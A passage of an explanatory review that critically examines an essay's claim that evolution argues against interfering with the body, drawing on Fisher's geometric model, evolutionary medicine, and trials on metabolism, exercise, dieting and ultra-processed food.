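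A second draft, the FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (27 October 2026), relies more heavily on mechanisms. It concerns diseases caused by faults in a single gene. Different patients may have different faults in the same gene, so each may need a slightly different version of the therapy. BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy* reports that in 2024 Peter Marks, then head of the FDA's biologics centre, joked about the three billion letters of the human genome: "I don't think we can have three billion visits to the FDA a year."

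Under the October draft, a company defines in advance how far its versions may vary. After approval, it can usually add a version within those limits based on laboratory tests, without first trying it in patients. Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) notes that this applies only where the link between laboratory and patient results is well understood and predictable. Otherwise, the FDA expects clinical data. The limits are meant to keep each new version close enough to the tested ones that their results still apply.

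The danger is again an effect outside the intended pathway. A gene-editing therapy carries a short guide molecule that matches the faulty stretch of DNA, and each new version has a new guide. The new version may repair the fault but also cut the genome somewhere else. Researchers can look for such cuts in laboratory tests, but a small study may miss a harm that affects one patient in a hundred or takes years to appear. The FDA therefore expects companies to keep collecting data after approval on safety and, if the therapy might wear off, on benefits.

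Neither draft is binding. The FDA still listed the February document as a draft in June 2026, and the comment period for the October one ran until 27 November. Makary and Prasad have left the agency, but their successors are continuing the policy.

The FDA is also giving mechanisms more weight for common diseases. Makary and Prasad announced in February 2026 that the default for new drugs would become one good trial with confirming evidence, whereas the agency had generally expected two trials. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) lists mechanistic information as one kind of evidence that can support the single trial. Makary and Prasad wrote that the agency might still ask for a second trial if a drug's mechanism is vague or if the first trial measured only a proxy.

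## Does evolution give a reason not to interfere with the body?

People deciding what to eat usually can't test a theory about the body on thousands of patients, as a drug company can, so some rely on biochemistry they have read about. *Your body is not a white box*, an essay on LessWrong, opens with people who believe berries are bad for them because a missing enzyme lets plant chemicals called phenols build up in the body. They base this on a handful of 1990s studies, mostly of autistic children. The author doesn't know whether the theory is true, and thinks nobody needs to know that to be healthy, since many fit people have never opened a biology textbook.

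The author has no medical training, calls the argument an intuition, and offers their own ability to run mountain marathons as evidence. They wrote the essay quickly for Inkhaven, a residency whose members publish a blog post every day for a month. Slime Mold Time Mold's monthly blog round-up, *Links for April 2026* (2026), dates the first two Inkhavens to November 2025 and April 2026, so the essay is probably from one of those months.

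The argument has four premises:

1. Even small parts of the body's chemistry are intricate and behave in unexpected ways.
2. Someone who understands one part perfectly still doesn't know how it affects the rest.
3. Understanding how something works is not the same as being able to predict what it will do.
4. Evolution has optimised the body for billions of years, so moving it out of distribution is likely to upset a careful balance.

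The author concludes that people should look after their health by asking what sort of environment their habits resemble and how a body built for hunter-gatherers would respond to it, rather than by studying detailed biochemistry. But the author thinks minor adjustments are probably safe, because they keep the body within the range of conditions it evolved for. The author also considers knowledge of mechanisms much more useful for repairs, where the fault can be obvious, as with a broken shinbone.

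The points about intricate parts, unknown connections and poor predictability are reasons to distrust a forecast based on biochemistry. Chaos and the theory of the second best support these points. But they aren't reasons to leave the body alone, since someone who accepts all three can still take a pill that saved lives in a large trial. The case against interfering depends on the premise about evolution, because only that premise implies, before any test, that a change will probably do harm.

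### The odds of a lucky change

Herrington (2026), in *Changes to an optimised thing make it worse*, illustrates the idea with a watch from an alien planet. Its new owner replaces a gear because the watch runs slow, removes a spring that seems to cause a wobble, and sands an uneven disk into a perfect circle. Each repair seems sensible, but the watch ends up worse. The new gear follows the wrong kind of year and expands differently in the heat. The spring had corrected for heat, and the uneven disk had allowed for the planet's elliptical orbit. Herrington compares a well-tuned object to a climber at the top of a mountain, for whom every step leads down.

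In 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher worked out the odds that a random change to an organism helps it. *Fisher's geometric model* treats an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, such as body temperature or bone density. One point is the optimum, the best combination of traits for the organism's environment. A change helps if it moves the organism closer to the optimum.

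With only two traits, the space is as flat as a map. Suppose a walker is 1 km from a well and walks 0.5 km in a random direction. She ends up closer to the well if her direction is within about 75 degrees of the right one, which happens 42% of the time. For any number of traits, a step of size r from a distance d gives

(new distance)² = d² + r² − 2dr × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the step and the direction of the optimum. The new distance is shorter than the old one when cos θ is greater than r / 2d. If the direction is random and there are n traits, cos θ averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√n. For large n it roughly follows a normal distribution, so

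chance that the change helps = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

With 100 traits and a distance of 1, a random change of size 0.1 helps 31% of the time, and a change of size 0.5 helps only 0.6% of the time. In a hundred dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the well, and a step at right angles always leads further away. The results also vary less in a hundred dimensions. A 0.5 km step on the flat map can end anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 km from the well, while about 19 in 20 such steps in a hundred dimensions end between 1.03 and 1.20 km from it. Herrington describes the same effect without the mathematics, saying that a gamble between a big loss and a small win becomes a "definitely medium loss".

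The model partly supports the essay's caveat about small adjustments. A random change of 0.1 is more likely to hurt than help, but on average it leaves the organism only about 0.5% further from the optimum, compared with 12% for a change of 0.5. However, 25 unrelated changes of 0.1 typically move the organism about 0.5 from where it started, so taking 25 supplements picked at random may have the same effect as one large change.

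Nobody knows the values of n and d for a human body, so these percentages show only how the odds depend on size and distance. The model also assumes that there is one optimum and that a change can affect every trait at once. A treatment that affects only a few traits has better odds.

### Firebreaks in the wrong place

In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle published a theory they called *highly optimised tolerance*. According to the theory, a system tuned to withstand the disturbances it usually meets can become very fragile to others. People often call such systems "robust yet fragile".

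A simplified version of Carlson and Doyle's forest example shows how the theory works. A forester has 100 plots in a row and plants a tree in all but four, which she leaves empty as firebreaks. A spark starts a fire that spreads in both directions until it reaches a break or the end of the row. For as long as anyone remembers, sparks have come only from a road beside the first 20 plots, so she puts her breaks at plots 5, 10, 15 and 20.

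| Position of the firebreaks | Trees lost to a spark near the old road | Trees lost to a spark elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Plots 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Plots 20, 40, 60 and 80 | 19 | 19 or 20 |

Her arrangement works much better than even spacing until somebody builds a road at the other end of the forest. That end is fragile because she put all her breaks where they had always been needed.

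Feedback involves a similar trade-off, which Hendrik Bode analysed mathematically in the 1940s. The operator who adds 0.3 times the error to the input at each step can cancel a constant disturbance completely. But suppose the disturbance alternates, pushing the output up by 1 at one step and down by 1 at the next. With a = 2, the errors settle at about 1.43 in alternating directions, compared with 1 without corrections, because each correction arrives just as the disturbance reverses.

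Blood clotting may be a biological case. It seals a cut within minutes, and people have always had cuts. In someone who sits almost still on a ten-hour flight, the same system can form a dangerous clot in a leg vein.

This theory gives some support to the essay's premise about evolution but conflicts with the caveat about small adjustments. In the theory, a change's familiarity matters as well as its size. A night without food is a big change in the supply of energy, but most healthy adults cope with it easily because their ancestors often went hungry. The heart patients in CAST took well under a gram of encainide or flecainide a day, and their death rate more than doubled. A person can't tell whether a new substance is a small adjustment without trying it or knowing how it acts.

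### How far from the optimum?

Fisher's model gives a reason to leave the body alone only if the body is already near its optimum. The table shows how the odds change with distance from it, again with 100 traits.

| Size of a random change | Chance it helps at distance 1 | Chance it helps at distance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 1 | Less than one in a million | 16% |

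If Herrington's traveller took an unaltered watch home to Earth, it would keep bad time because its disk was shaped for the alien planet's orbit, and sanding the disk might help. According to the essay, the body was built for hunter-gatherer life, which few people now lead. The more modern life differs from that life, the less well the body is likely to suit its present surroundings, and the more likely a change is to help. This weakens the essay's argument against interfering.

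Most random changes still do harm at distance 5, but less than at distance 1. A change of size 0.5 increases the distance by 0.5% on average, rather than 12%. Someone who can measure the result and undo the failures would need about three attempts to find a change that helps, rather than about 160.

The essay cites an experiment with bacteria as evidence of how far evolution can go. Richard Lenski began it in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*, which his laboratory moves to fresh flasks of the same sugary liquid every day. Because the researchers regularly freeze samples, they can thaw an ancestor and have it compete with its descendants. In a 2013 analysis by Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski, bacteria after 50,000 generations grew about 70% faster than their ancestor when the two competed.

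Wiser and colleagues compared two curves for this improvement, one that levels off at a maximum and a power law that keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Under the power law, each doubling of time in the long run multiplies fitness by the same small factor. The power law fitted better. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted the later results well, while the curve with a maximum predicted too little improvement.

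The essay's author uses this to answer people who think evolution is too clumsy a designer to trust, since it can keep improving an organism for a very long time. That is a fair reading, but the experiment is also evidence against the idea that the body is at an optimum. The bacteria were still improving after 50,000 generations in an unchanging environment. The same number of human generations would take well over a million years, and our ancestors' surroundings changed repeatedly in that time. Our ancestors also lived in far smaller populations than bacteria do, so fewer useful mutations arose for selection to act on.

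Each flask of bacteria holds hundreds of millions of cells by the end of a day, and useful mutations among them are rare. The experiment suggests that evolved organisms can be improved in many ways, but that somebody picking changes at random would hardly ever find an improvement.

### Treatments have a direction

Doctors choose treatments with some idea of what will help, and even a rough idea improves the odds. Suppose a treatment of size 0.5 points 70 degrees away from the ideal direction, so that most of its effect doesn't move the patient toward the optimum. From a distance of 1, it still brings the patient about 5% closer. A random change of that size would fail to bring the patient any closer 99.4% of the time. Once the angle is known, the number of traits doesn't affect the result.

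A doctor can choose the direction of an intervention from a mechanism or from results in earlier patients. Both can mislead, as the drugs in CAST showed. But Fisher's model can't be used to estimate how often they do, because it describes mutations, and nobody chooses the direction of a mutation.

*Evolutionary mismatch*, harm that arises because an organism lives in conditions unlike those that shaped it, can also suggest which way to intervene. *Be fruitful and multiply* (Morris 2019), a philosopher's draft on mismatch in medical research, gives scurvy as an example. Most mammals make their own vitamin C. The ancestors of monkeys and apes lost this ability, presumably because they ate so much fruit that they didn't need it. Their descendants did well until some people went on long voyages without fruit or vegetables. Giving sailors fruit restores the part of the ancestral environment that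 they were missing.

A vitamin tablet would also cure the sailors, although no ancestor ever took one. The cure depends on one ingredient of the ancestral environment, and the idea of mismatch doesn't identify which. A ship differs from the savanna in many ways, including its salt meat, hammocks and all-male crew, and someone still has to find the difference that makes the sailors ill.

Short sight shows how hard this can be. Morris describes one hypothesis in which modern food makes cells less sensitive to insulin, so the pancreas releases more of it. The extra insulin would raise the level of a growth factor, which would interfere with the signals that stop the eye growing. The eye would then become too long and focus distant objects in front of the retina. This is a long chain of uncertain steps, like the one about the supplement and heart attacks, and Morris stresses that it is untested.

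A rival hypothesis is that modern children spend too little time in daylight. Researchers tested this in 12 schools in Guangzhou, China, by giving six-year-olds in half of the schools an extra 40-minute outdoor class every school day. After three years, 30.4% of these children had become short-sighted, compared with 39.5% in the other schools. Both hypotheses start from the fact that modern children live differently from hunter-gatherer children, so that fact gave no reason to prefer either one. The trial supports more time outdoors. It doesn't rule out an effect of food, but glasses correct short sight whatever the cause.

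In other cases, a modern drug may be the easiest way to recreate ancestral conditions. Women in forager societies usually have children earlier and more often than women in rich countries, and breastfeed for longer, so they may have fewer than 100 menstrual cycles in a lifetime. Each cycle makes cells in the reproductive organs divide, which gives cancerous mutations more chances to appear. Some researchers have therefore proposed using contraceptive pills to reduce the number of cycles, while others argue that the evidence doesn't support this. A rule against interfering with evolution is little help to a woman deciding whether to take the pill, because a drug her ancestors never took could bring her number of cycles closer to theirs.

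Morris recommends using mismatch to narrow the search for treatments, not as proof that a treatment will work. The myopia trial followed this pattern. But a search limited to ancestral conditions would miss some of the best options, such as vaccinating children against measles. Measles needs a connected population of several hundred thousand people to keep circulating, so small bands of foragers couldn't have sustained it, but restoring those conditions today would mean breaking up cities.

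### Health and reproduction

Even a body at the optimum might not be healthy, because natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants. Morris gives the example of a childless woman of 30 who has been sterilised and has no close relatives. Her health can get better or worse for decades without affecting how many copies of her genes reach the next generation. Similarly, breast cancer late in life can be devastating for a woman but have little effect on how many descendants she has.

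Selection can also keep a disease in the population. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have a severe blood disease. If the gene makes up 10% of the copies in a population, about 18% of people carry one copy and 1% carry two. Suppose those with two copies die before having children. Selection then keeps the gene stable at that level if malaria reduces the reproduction of people without it by about 11%, even though one child in a hundred is gravely ill. If malaria disappears, the gene no longer protects anyone, but the disease remains for many generations.

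The conditions that shaped the body were also not especially healthy. In a 2007 review of modern hunter-gatherers, Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan estimated that only 57% of children lived to 15. Past foragers may have done better or worse, but many children die in that way of life even if the body is suited to it.

Selection still acts on health, since a sailor who dies of scurvy at 20 has no more children. The argument for trusting evolution is strongest for traits that affect survival and fertility early in life, and much weaker for the heart disease and cancer of old age. Those are also the diseases that people in rich countries most often take drugs to prevent.

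Evolution gives a reason to be careful about suppressing some symptoms. Morris cites a list by Randolph Nesse and George Williams, two founders of evolutionary medicine, of six evolutionary reasons why people get ill. Besides novel environments, another reason is that an unpleasant symptom may be a defence. A cough helps to clear the lungs of someone with pneumonia, so suppressing it could do harm. But the list also includes leftovers of past evolution, such as a throat in which food has to pass the opening of the windpipe. This arrangement makes choking possible, and its evolutionary origin is no reason to hesitate to help someone who is choking.

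### Why haven't we evolved that way?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg proposed a more careful way to use evolution when judging enhancements, such as drugs to improve memory. EA Forum's *Evolution heuristic*, an entry in an online reference on effective altruism, gives the question they would ask about any proposed improvement: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If nobody can answer this question, which they call the *evolutionary optimality challenge*, they presume that the intervention will backfire.

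There are three types of answer:

- **Changed trade-offs.** The trait was too costly in the past but isn't now. For example, a body that used more energy to heal faster might have starved, but most people in rich countries can afford the extra food.
- **Value discordance.** People want something that selection doesn't favour. Contraception is the clearest case, because it would be a disaster for a gene and is often exactly what a couple wants.
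- **Evolutionary restrictions.** Selection couldn't have produced the change. No series of mutations leads to a titanium hip, and a throat that kept food away from the windpipe might need many changes at once, with worse throats along the way.

This is more useful than a general warning against interfering, because the answer depends on the treatment. PCSK9, the protein that evolocumab blocks, is a good test case. Liver cells have surface receptors that pull LDL cholesterol out of the blood. A receptor normally returns to the surface after delivering its cholesterol and can be used many times. PCSK9 attaches to receptors and causes the cell to destroy them, which leaves more cholesterol in the blood. People born with a disabled copy of the PCSK9 gene keep more receptors, which is why the carriers in the 2006 study had less LDL cholesterol.

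Evolutionary restrictions can't explain why most people still have two working copies. A change to a single letter of DNA is enough to disable a copy, and about 1 in 40 of the Black participants in the 2006 study had inherited such a change. The supposed improvement had already arisen but hadn't spread to everyone.

Value discordance is a better answer. Most heart attacks happen after people have finished having children, so a gene that prevents heart attacks adds few descendants. Changed trade-offs may also have contributed. Hunter-gatherers today tend to have low cholesterol and little heart disease, so a mutation that lowered cholesterol further would have given their ancestors little benefit. PCSK9 may also have been useful in the past, perhaps when food was short, but this is a guess.

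These answers remove the presumption that blocking PCSK9 will backfire, but they aren't evidence that it is safe. An equally plausible answer fits the drugs in CAST, which slowed the heart's electrical signals and killed people. Even if slower signals protected people, evolution might not have produced them, because the benefit would have gone to people who had survived a heart attack, who were rare in the past and had mostly finished having children.

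The two cases differ because of records of what happened to people. Carriers of a disabled PCSK9 gene had lived with the change since before birth. In 2006 researchers described a healthy 32-year-old woman with no working copy of the gene. Her LDL cholesterol was 14 mg/dL, whereas a typical adult's is over 100. Her case can't rule out a rare harm, but it shows that an adult can live without the protein. The evolocumab trial of more than 27,000 patients found no significant increase in serious side effects over about two years.

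There may still be a drawback. In 2016 Brian Ference and colleagues found that variants of the PCSK9 gene that lower LDL cholesterol were associated with a somewhat higher risk of diabetes, mainly in people whose blood sugar was already raised. The challenge gives researchers a reason to look for such hidden drawbacks, and this may be its most practical use. Finding them matters more as treatments become harder to reverse. A patient who develops a problem on evolocumab can stop the injections, but researchers are now testing gene editing that would disable PCSK9 for life.

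### What the body "thinks"

The essay's own method starts from a person's habits rather than a proposed treatment. Its author lists the features of the environment those habits imply, works out which body would do best there, and predicts that the person's body will change in that direction. The main example is weight loss. The author writes that the body takes "whatever actions it thinks necessary" to survive as a hunter-gatherer.

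This is functional reasoning, like the hotel guest's reasoning about the alarm clock. An outcome-based rule for health might be "if you sleep badly on days when you drink coffee after lunch, stop drinking it after lunch". Someone can follow this rule without any view about caffeine, evolution or what their body's processes are for. If their sleep doesn't improve, they can try something else.

Someone who says that the body "thinks" it is somewhere, by contrast, makes at least two claims about its inside. One is that the body detects certain signs of its surroundings. The other is that evolution has given it a response to those signs that suits the place where they used to occur. Researchers could disprove either claim by looking inside and finding no such sensor or no such response. The word "thinks" isn't evidence for either claim, since an observer can attribute beliefs even to a doorstop.

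Sometimes both claims are true. When people move from the coast to a high mountain town, their bodies make more red blood cells, as functional reasoning would predict given the thinner air. The kidneys detect that they are getting less oxygen and release a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce more cells. Heavy smokers at sea level can also develop extra red cells, because carbon monoxide from the smoke reduces how much oxygen the blood can carry. The smoker's body can be described as responding as if it were on a mountain. This summarizes how the kidneys work, but someone who knew only that humans evolved to live at different altitudes would have had no reason to predict it.

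The purpose of the body's response to high altitude doesn't determine its details. Many people who live high in the Andes have much more haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, than people at sea level. Tibetans at similar heights have much less than the Andeans, often close to sea-level amounts. Some Andeans make so many red cells that their blood thickens and they develop chronic mountain sickness. The claim that the body will do what it needs to survive at altitude fits all of these people equally well, so it can't be used to predict which of them will become ill.

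The essay's author expects the ability to adapt to be among the most important things evolution gave us, because our ancestors lived by the sea, in deserts and on mountains. But a body can adapt only with the equipment it has inherited. A sailor on a long voyage without vitamin C would ideally make his own. Human cells still contain the remains of the gene for the last step in making it, but the gene is broken, so the sailor's body can't adapt, however long the voyage lasts, and he develops scurvy.

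## What does the evidence on diet, exercise and weight show?

*Your body is not a white box* uses weight loss as its main example. Suppose someone alternates between near-fasting and eating a little more, often goes to bed hungry, and hardly exercises. These habits resemble life in a place with regular famines, where moving around brings in no food. The author reasons that the best body for such a place would use little energy, store fat whenever it could, and move as little as possible, so dieting produces the kind of body the dieter is trying to escape. The author recommends eating regularly, eating enough to satisfy hunger, and taking up long-distance exercise, since fat is no advantage to someone who walks 30 km a day.

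This argument makes three claims that researchers can test:

1. The body adjusts how much energy it uses, so "calories out" doesn't depend only on how much a person exercises.
2. Eating little makes the body use less energy and store more fat.
3. Eating plenty and exercising over long distances makes the body leaner.

The author calls the approach "entirely theoretical" and doesn't know how long it would take to work. The author expects people to gain weight at first and suggests measuring progress by endurance instead of weight. A person who follows the advice and gets heavier therefore can't tell whether it is failing or just slow.

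One reader replied that they walked 80 minutes a day to and from work and had hiked for years, but had never lost weight that way. They said only a GLP-1 drug, which imitates a gut hormone and reduces appetite, had helped. The author answered that they might need more vigorous exercise. One case is weak evidence, but without saying how much exercise is enough, the author could give the same answer to anyone who didn't lose weight by walking.

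### Does the body limit how much energy it uses?

A person who uses 2,500 kcal a day (the "calories" on food labels) might use 1,500 at rest, 250 to digest food and 750 to move. If they start burning another 200 kcal a day by running, the usual *additive* model predicts that they will use 2,700. Herman Pontzer, an anthropologist at Duke University, argues that the body offsets exercise by using less energy elsewhere, a hypothesis known as *constrained energy expenditure*.

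To measure total energy use, researchers give people water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body only in water, while the oxygen leaves in both water and carbon dioxide. The difference between the two rates of loss shows how much carbon dioxide a person produced, and so how much energy they used. In 2012 Pontzer and colleagues used this method with 30 Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. After adjusting for body size, they found that the Hadza used about as much energy as far less active Americans.

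*Deciphering the constrained total energy expenditure model in humans* describes later data on 332 adults, in which total energy use rose with activity and then levelled off among the most active people. A critical review, *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity Additive*, quotes a book in which Pontzer wrote that activity "has almost no bearing on the number of calories that you burn each day".

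His more recent work supports a weaker claim. In *The evidence for constrained total energy expenditure in humans and other animals* (2026), Pontzer and Trexler found that when people took up aerobic exercise, such as running, their total energy use rose by about 30% of what the additive model predicts. At that rate, 200 kcal of running adds about 60 kcal to the day's total. According to Banker's *Защо упражненията не помагат особено, ако се опитвате да отслабнете* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, they pooled 14 studies with about 450 participants. Total energy use rose by about half the expected amount in people who ate as usual, and often didn't rise at all in people who were also dieting.

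Critics have found no such effect. *Longitudinal and cross-sectional evidence that daily resting and activity energy expenditures are independent* (Yegian, Pachus and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 young adults who were asked to be active for ten days and to avoid activity for another ten. In the active period they used about 250 kcal a day more on activity and 272 more in total, and their resting energy use didn't fall. *Physical activity is directly associated with total energy expenditure* (Howard, Prado-Nóvoa and colleagues, 2025) also found that total energy use rose steadily with activity, with no sign of a limit.

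Yegian and colleagues add that measurement errors can look like compensation. Researchers often calculate the energy used in activity by subtracting the resting rate from 90% of the total. Suppose three people each use 2,500 kcal in total and 1,500 at rest, which leaves 750 for activity. If the equipment measures one person's resting rate as 1,600 and another's as 1,400, their calculated activity becomes 650 and 850. The person with the lowest measured resting rate then appears to be the most active, although all three are identical. This problem may affect a well-known estimate, from 1,756 adults, that the body offsets 28% of the energy used in activity. The University of Aberdeen's *Increasing long-term exercise reduces the amount of calories we burn* reports that, in the same research, people with obesity compensated more.

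The critics' experiment lasted ten days, which may be too short for the body to adapt. Tel Aviv University's *Why Exercise Alone Often Isn't Enough for Weight Loss* (2026) describes a study in which people who exercised more got fitter and lost fat, but their resting metabolism fell and their livers and kidneys shrank.

The two sides also partly measure different things. Someone who runs in the morning and spends the evening on the sofa will use less energy than the additive model predicts, even if their resting rate hasn't changed. Pontzer and Trexler's figure includes this kind of saving, whereas Yegian and colleagues tested only for a fall in the resting rate. Either kind of saving would support the essay, since its author counts restlessness and fidgeting among the ways the body controls its energy use. So the first claim is partly right. When people exercise more, they often use less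 extra energy than they expect, particularly if they are dieting, but their total use usually still rises.

### Diet or activity?

If the Hadza don't use unusual amounts of energy, something else must explain why they are lean. *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Luke and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,213 adults from 34 populations, including hunter-gatherers, herders, farmers and city dwellers. People in richer countries used more energy in total because they were bigger. Adjusted for body size, their energy use was about 6% lower than that of people in the least developed populations. They used less energy at rest and about the same amount in activity.

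Lower energy use explained at most a tenth of the extra body fat in richer countries. Men in the most developed countries had 12.5 percentage points more body fat than Hadza men. A difference in energy use as large as the biggest gap between economic groups was associated with less than one percentage point more body fat.

McGrosky and colleagues attribute most of the rest to diet, but they didn't measure how much people ate. They reasoned that people whose weight is steady must absorb as much energy as they use, so populations that use more must also eat or absorb more. Data from a single point in time can't show what caused the difference. Activity might still affect weight in some way other than burning energy, and McGrosky and colleagues mention that it may help to regulate hunger. So the comparison counts against the idea that hunter-gatherers walk off their fat, but not against every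 version of the essay's theory.

### What happens to people who eat less?

A smaller body needs less energy, so anyone who loses weight will use less than before. The essay's second claim requires energy use to fall by more than the smaller body explains. Researchers call this extra fall *metabolic adaptation*.

In 1995 Rudolph Leibel and colleagues found such a fall in people who had lost at least 10% of their weight and were holding it steady. Their total energy use was 6 to 8 kcal a day lower for each kilogram of fat-free tissue, or 300 to 400 kcal for someone with 50 kg of it. Fourteen contestants on the American television show *The Biggest Loser* are an extreme case. They lost an average of 58 kg through diet and hard exercise. Six years later they had regained 41 kg, and their resting energy use was still about 500 kcal a day lower than expected.

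Most dieters' metabolism slows much less than that. Catia Martins and colleagues reported in 2020 on 171 women who had lost about 12 kg. After four weeks at a stable weight, the women burned only 54 kcal a day less at rest than their new size predicted, and those with more slowing didn't regain more weight over the next two years. Among the television contestants, those who had kept off the most weight after six years had the most slowing, which is hard to explain if slowing causes regain. Kevin Hall, who led the research on the contestants, suggested in 2022 that the successful ones had kept exercising and that their bodies were compensating for it, as Pontzer's hypothesis would predict.

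Appetite seems to matter more than metabolism in limiting weight loss. In 2016 David Polidori, Hall and colleagues analysed a trial of canagliflozin, a diabetes drug that makes people lose sugar in their urine. Patients lost about 360 kcal a day this way without noticing. From the patients' weight changes, the researchers calculated that for every kilogram lost, patients ate about 100 kcal a day more and used only 20 to 30 kcal a day less. Together these responses come to about 125 kcal a day per kilogram, so they would cancel the whole 360 kcal once a patient had lost about 3 kg. This resembles proportional control, which reduces the effect of a disturbance but doesn't remove it.

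Real famine leads people to store fat afterwards. During the Second World War, researchers in Minnesota fed 36 healthy men about half their usual food for 24 weeks. The men lost around a quarter of their weight and became obsessed with food. When they could eat freely again, they ate enormous amounts and for a while had more body fat than before the experiment. But they were lean to begin with, so dieters with plenty of fat may not respond the same way.

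The essay also implies that irregular eating should be worse than steady eating, because the body should store more fat when famines are likely. A 2017 trial by John Trepanowski and colleagues tested a similar idea in 100 adults with obesity. One group ate a quarter of the energy they needed on one day and 125% on the next, while another ate 75% every day. After a year, compared with people who hadn't dieted, the first group had lost 6.0% of their weight and the second 5.3%, so alternating made no clear difference.

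The second claim is right that the body resists weight loss. But metabolism usually slows only a little, and hunger is the main difficulty for someone on a diet. The essay's theory that the body treats a diet as a famine would explain why people regain weight afterward, but so would any feedback that responds to lost weight.

### Does long-distance exercise make people lean?

*Aerobic Exercise and Weight Loss in Adults* (Jayedi, Soltani and colleagues, 2024) pooled 116 randomised trials with 6,880 adults who were overweight or had obesity. Those who exercised more lost more weight, up to 300 minutes a week. *The latest evidence and guidance in lifestyle and surgical interventions* gives the loss as 0.52 kg for every 30 minutes of weekly exercise. If each half-hour has the same effect, 150 minutes a week would reduce weight by about 2.6 kg and 300 minutes by about 5.2 kg. For someone who weighs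 100 kg, that is a real but modest loss.

Individual trials show that more exercise doesn't always mean more weight loss. *Changes in Weight, Waist Circumference and Compensatory Responses* describes a six-month trial in sedentary, overweight women past menopause. Groups that exercised for 72, 136 and 194 minutes a week lost 1.4, 2.1 and 1.5 kg. The first two groups lost about as much as predicted from the energy they burned, but the third lost only about half the predicted amount.

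Corby Martin and colleagues looked for the reason in a later trial called E-MECHANIC. They randomly assigned 198 adults to no exercise or to one of two amounts, about 700 or 1,760 kcal a week according to *Exercise-induced Changes in Central Adiposity During an RCT*. Resting metabolism, adjusted for body size and composition, didn't change significantly. The researchers reported in 2019 that the exercisers were eating more.

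| Group | Energy burned in exercise, per day | Extra energy eaten, per day | Share eaten back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less exercise | 100 kcal | 91 kcal | 91% |
| More exercise | 251 kcal | 124 kcal | 49% |

Even the group that exercised more lost less than 2 kg in 24 weeks. This study probably comes closest to testing the essay's advice in people who want to lose weight, since the participants exercised regularly and could eat as much as they liked. But they exercised only a few hours a week, and the author has in mind people who cover long distances.

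Endurance training has somewhat larger effects on body fat. Yegian and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which 32 people of normal weight trained for a half marathon over 44 weeks. The men lost 3.8 kg of fat and the women 2.0 kg, but they gained 1.6 and 1.2 kg of other tissue, mostly muscle and water, so they lost little weight overall. *Altered motivation states for physical activity and 'appetite' for movement* explains that their energy use also stopped rising as the training got harder, after week 20 in men and week 8 in women. In a more extreme case, six people ran across the United States, running about six marathons a week for 20 weeks, and lost an average of 4 kg. None of these people had obesity, so their results can't show what the same training would do for people with obesity, who might not manage it without injury.

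The published idea closest to the essay's third claim is high *energy flux*, which means both eating and burning a lot of energy. *Increasing Energy Flux to Maintain Diet-Induced Weight Loss* argues that people can't easily keep weight off by eating very little for the rest of their lives, and might do better by being active enough to eat more. This plan is for people who have already lost weight on a diet, whereas the essay's advice is to stop restricting food first. National Geographic also reports that exercise may help more with maintaining weight than with losing it. The third claim therefore has little support as a way to lose much weight, and is most plausible as a way to keep it off. Nobody seems to have tested the full advice in a trial.

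### Eating more like our ancestors

The essay's broader idea is that people should live in conditions closer to those that shaped the human body. Food is the easiest part of this idea to test. *Ultra-processed* foods, such as packaged snacks and soft drinks, are industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives. Hunter-gatherers had nothing like them. McGrosky and colleagues found that populations that ate more of these foods had more body fat, but such populations also differ in many other ways.

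In 2019 Hall and colleagues published a trial that removed most of these differences. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks. They received ultra-processed meals for two weeks and minimally processed meals for the other two, in random order. The meals offered on the two diets had the same amounts of energy, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they wanted. They ate about 500 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while on the minimally processed diet they lost 0.9 kg.

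The UPDATE trial, published in 2025 by Samuel Dicken and colleagues, compared minimally processed and ultra-processed diets in ordinary life. Researchers delivered food to the homes of 55 adults in England, who followed each diet for eight weeks. Both diets met official healthy eating guidelines. People lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. So avoiding ultra-processed food helped, but people also lost weight on ultra-processed food that was healthier than their usual diet.

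"Ultra-processed" may be too broad a category to guide someone's choices. In late 2024 Hall presented interim results from 18 people in a new trial. When their ultra-processed food was energy-dense and unusually tasty, they ate roughly 1,000 kcal a day more than on a minimally processed diet. When the researchers designed ultra-processed meals without these two features, they ate less than 200 kcal a day more. If the final results agree, much of the harm comes from properties that manufacturers could change, and knowing those properties would help people choose between two packaged meals that are both unlike anything their ancestors ate.

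People who reason from ancestral eating don't all arrive at the same diet either. In *Built for Fish, Not Fast Food*, Ryser interviews Nicole Bender, a professor of evolutionary medicine in Zurich, who says that human bodies haven't changed since the Neolithic period and blames ultra-processed food for many modern diseases. But she considers the Paleo diet too heavy in meat and recommends vegetables, pulses and wholegrains, much as the official Swiss guidelines do. The trials support her advice about processed food better than the evolutionary argument does, because Paleo advocates start from much the same argument and disagree with her about grain.

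### The hearts of the Tsimane

Perhaps the best-known evidence that traditional ways of life protect health comes from the Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in the Bolivian Amazon. In 2017 Hillard Kaplan and colleagues published results from heart scans of 705 Tsimane adults aged 40 or over. The scans measured calcium in the heart's arteries, which builds up as the arteries become diseased. About 85% of the Tsimane had none, and only 3% had a moderate or high amount. In a large American study of people of similar age, 14% had none and about half had a moderate or high amount.

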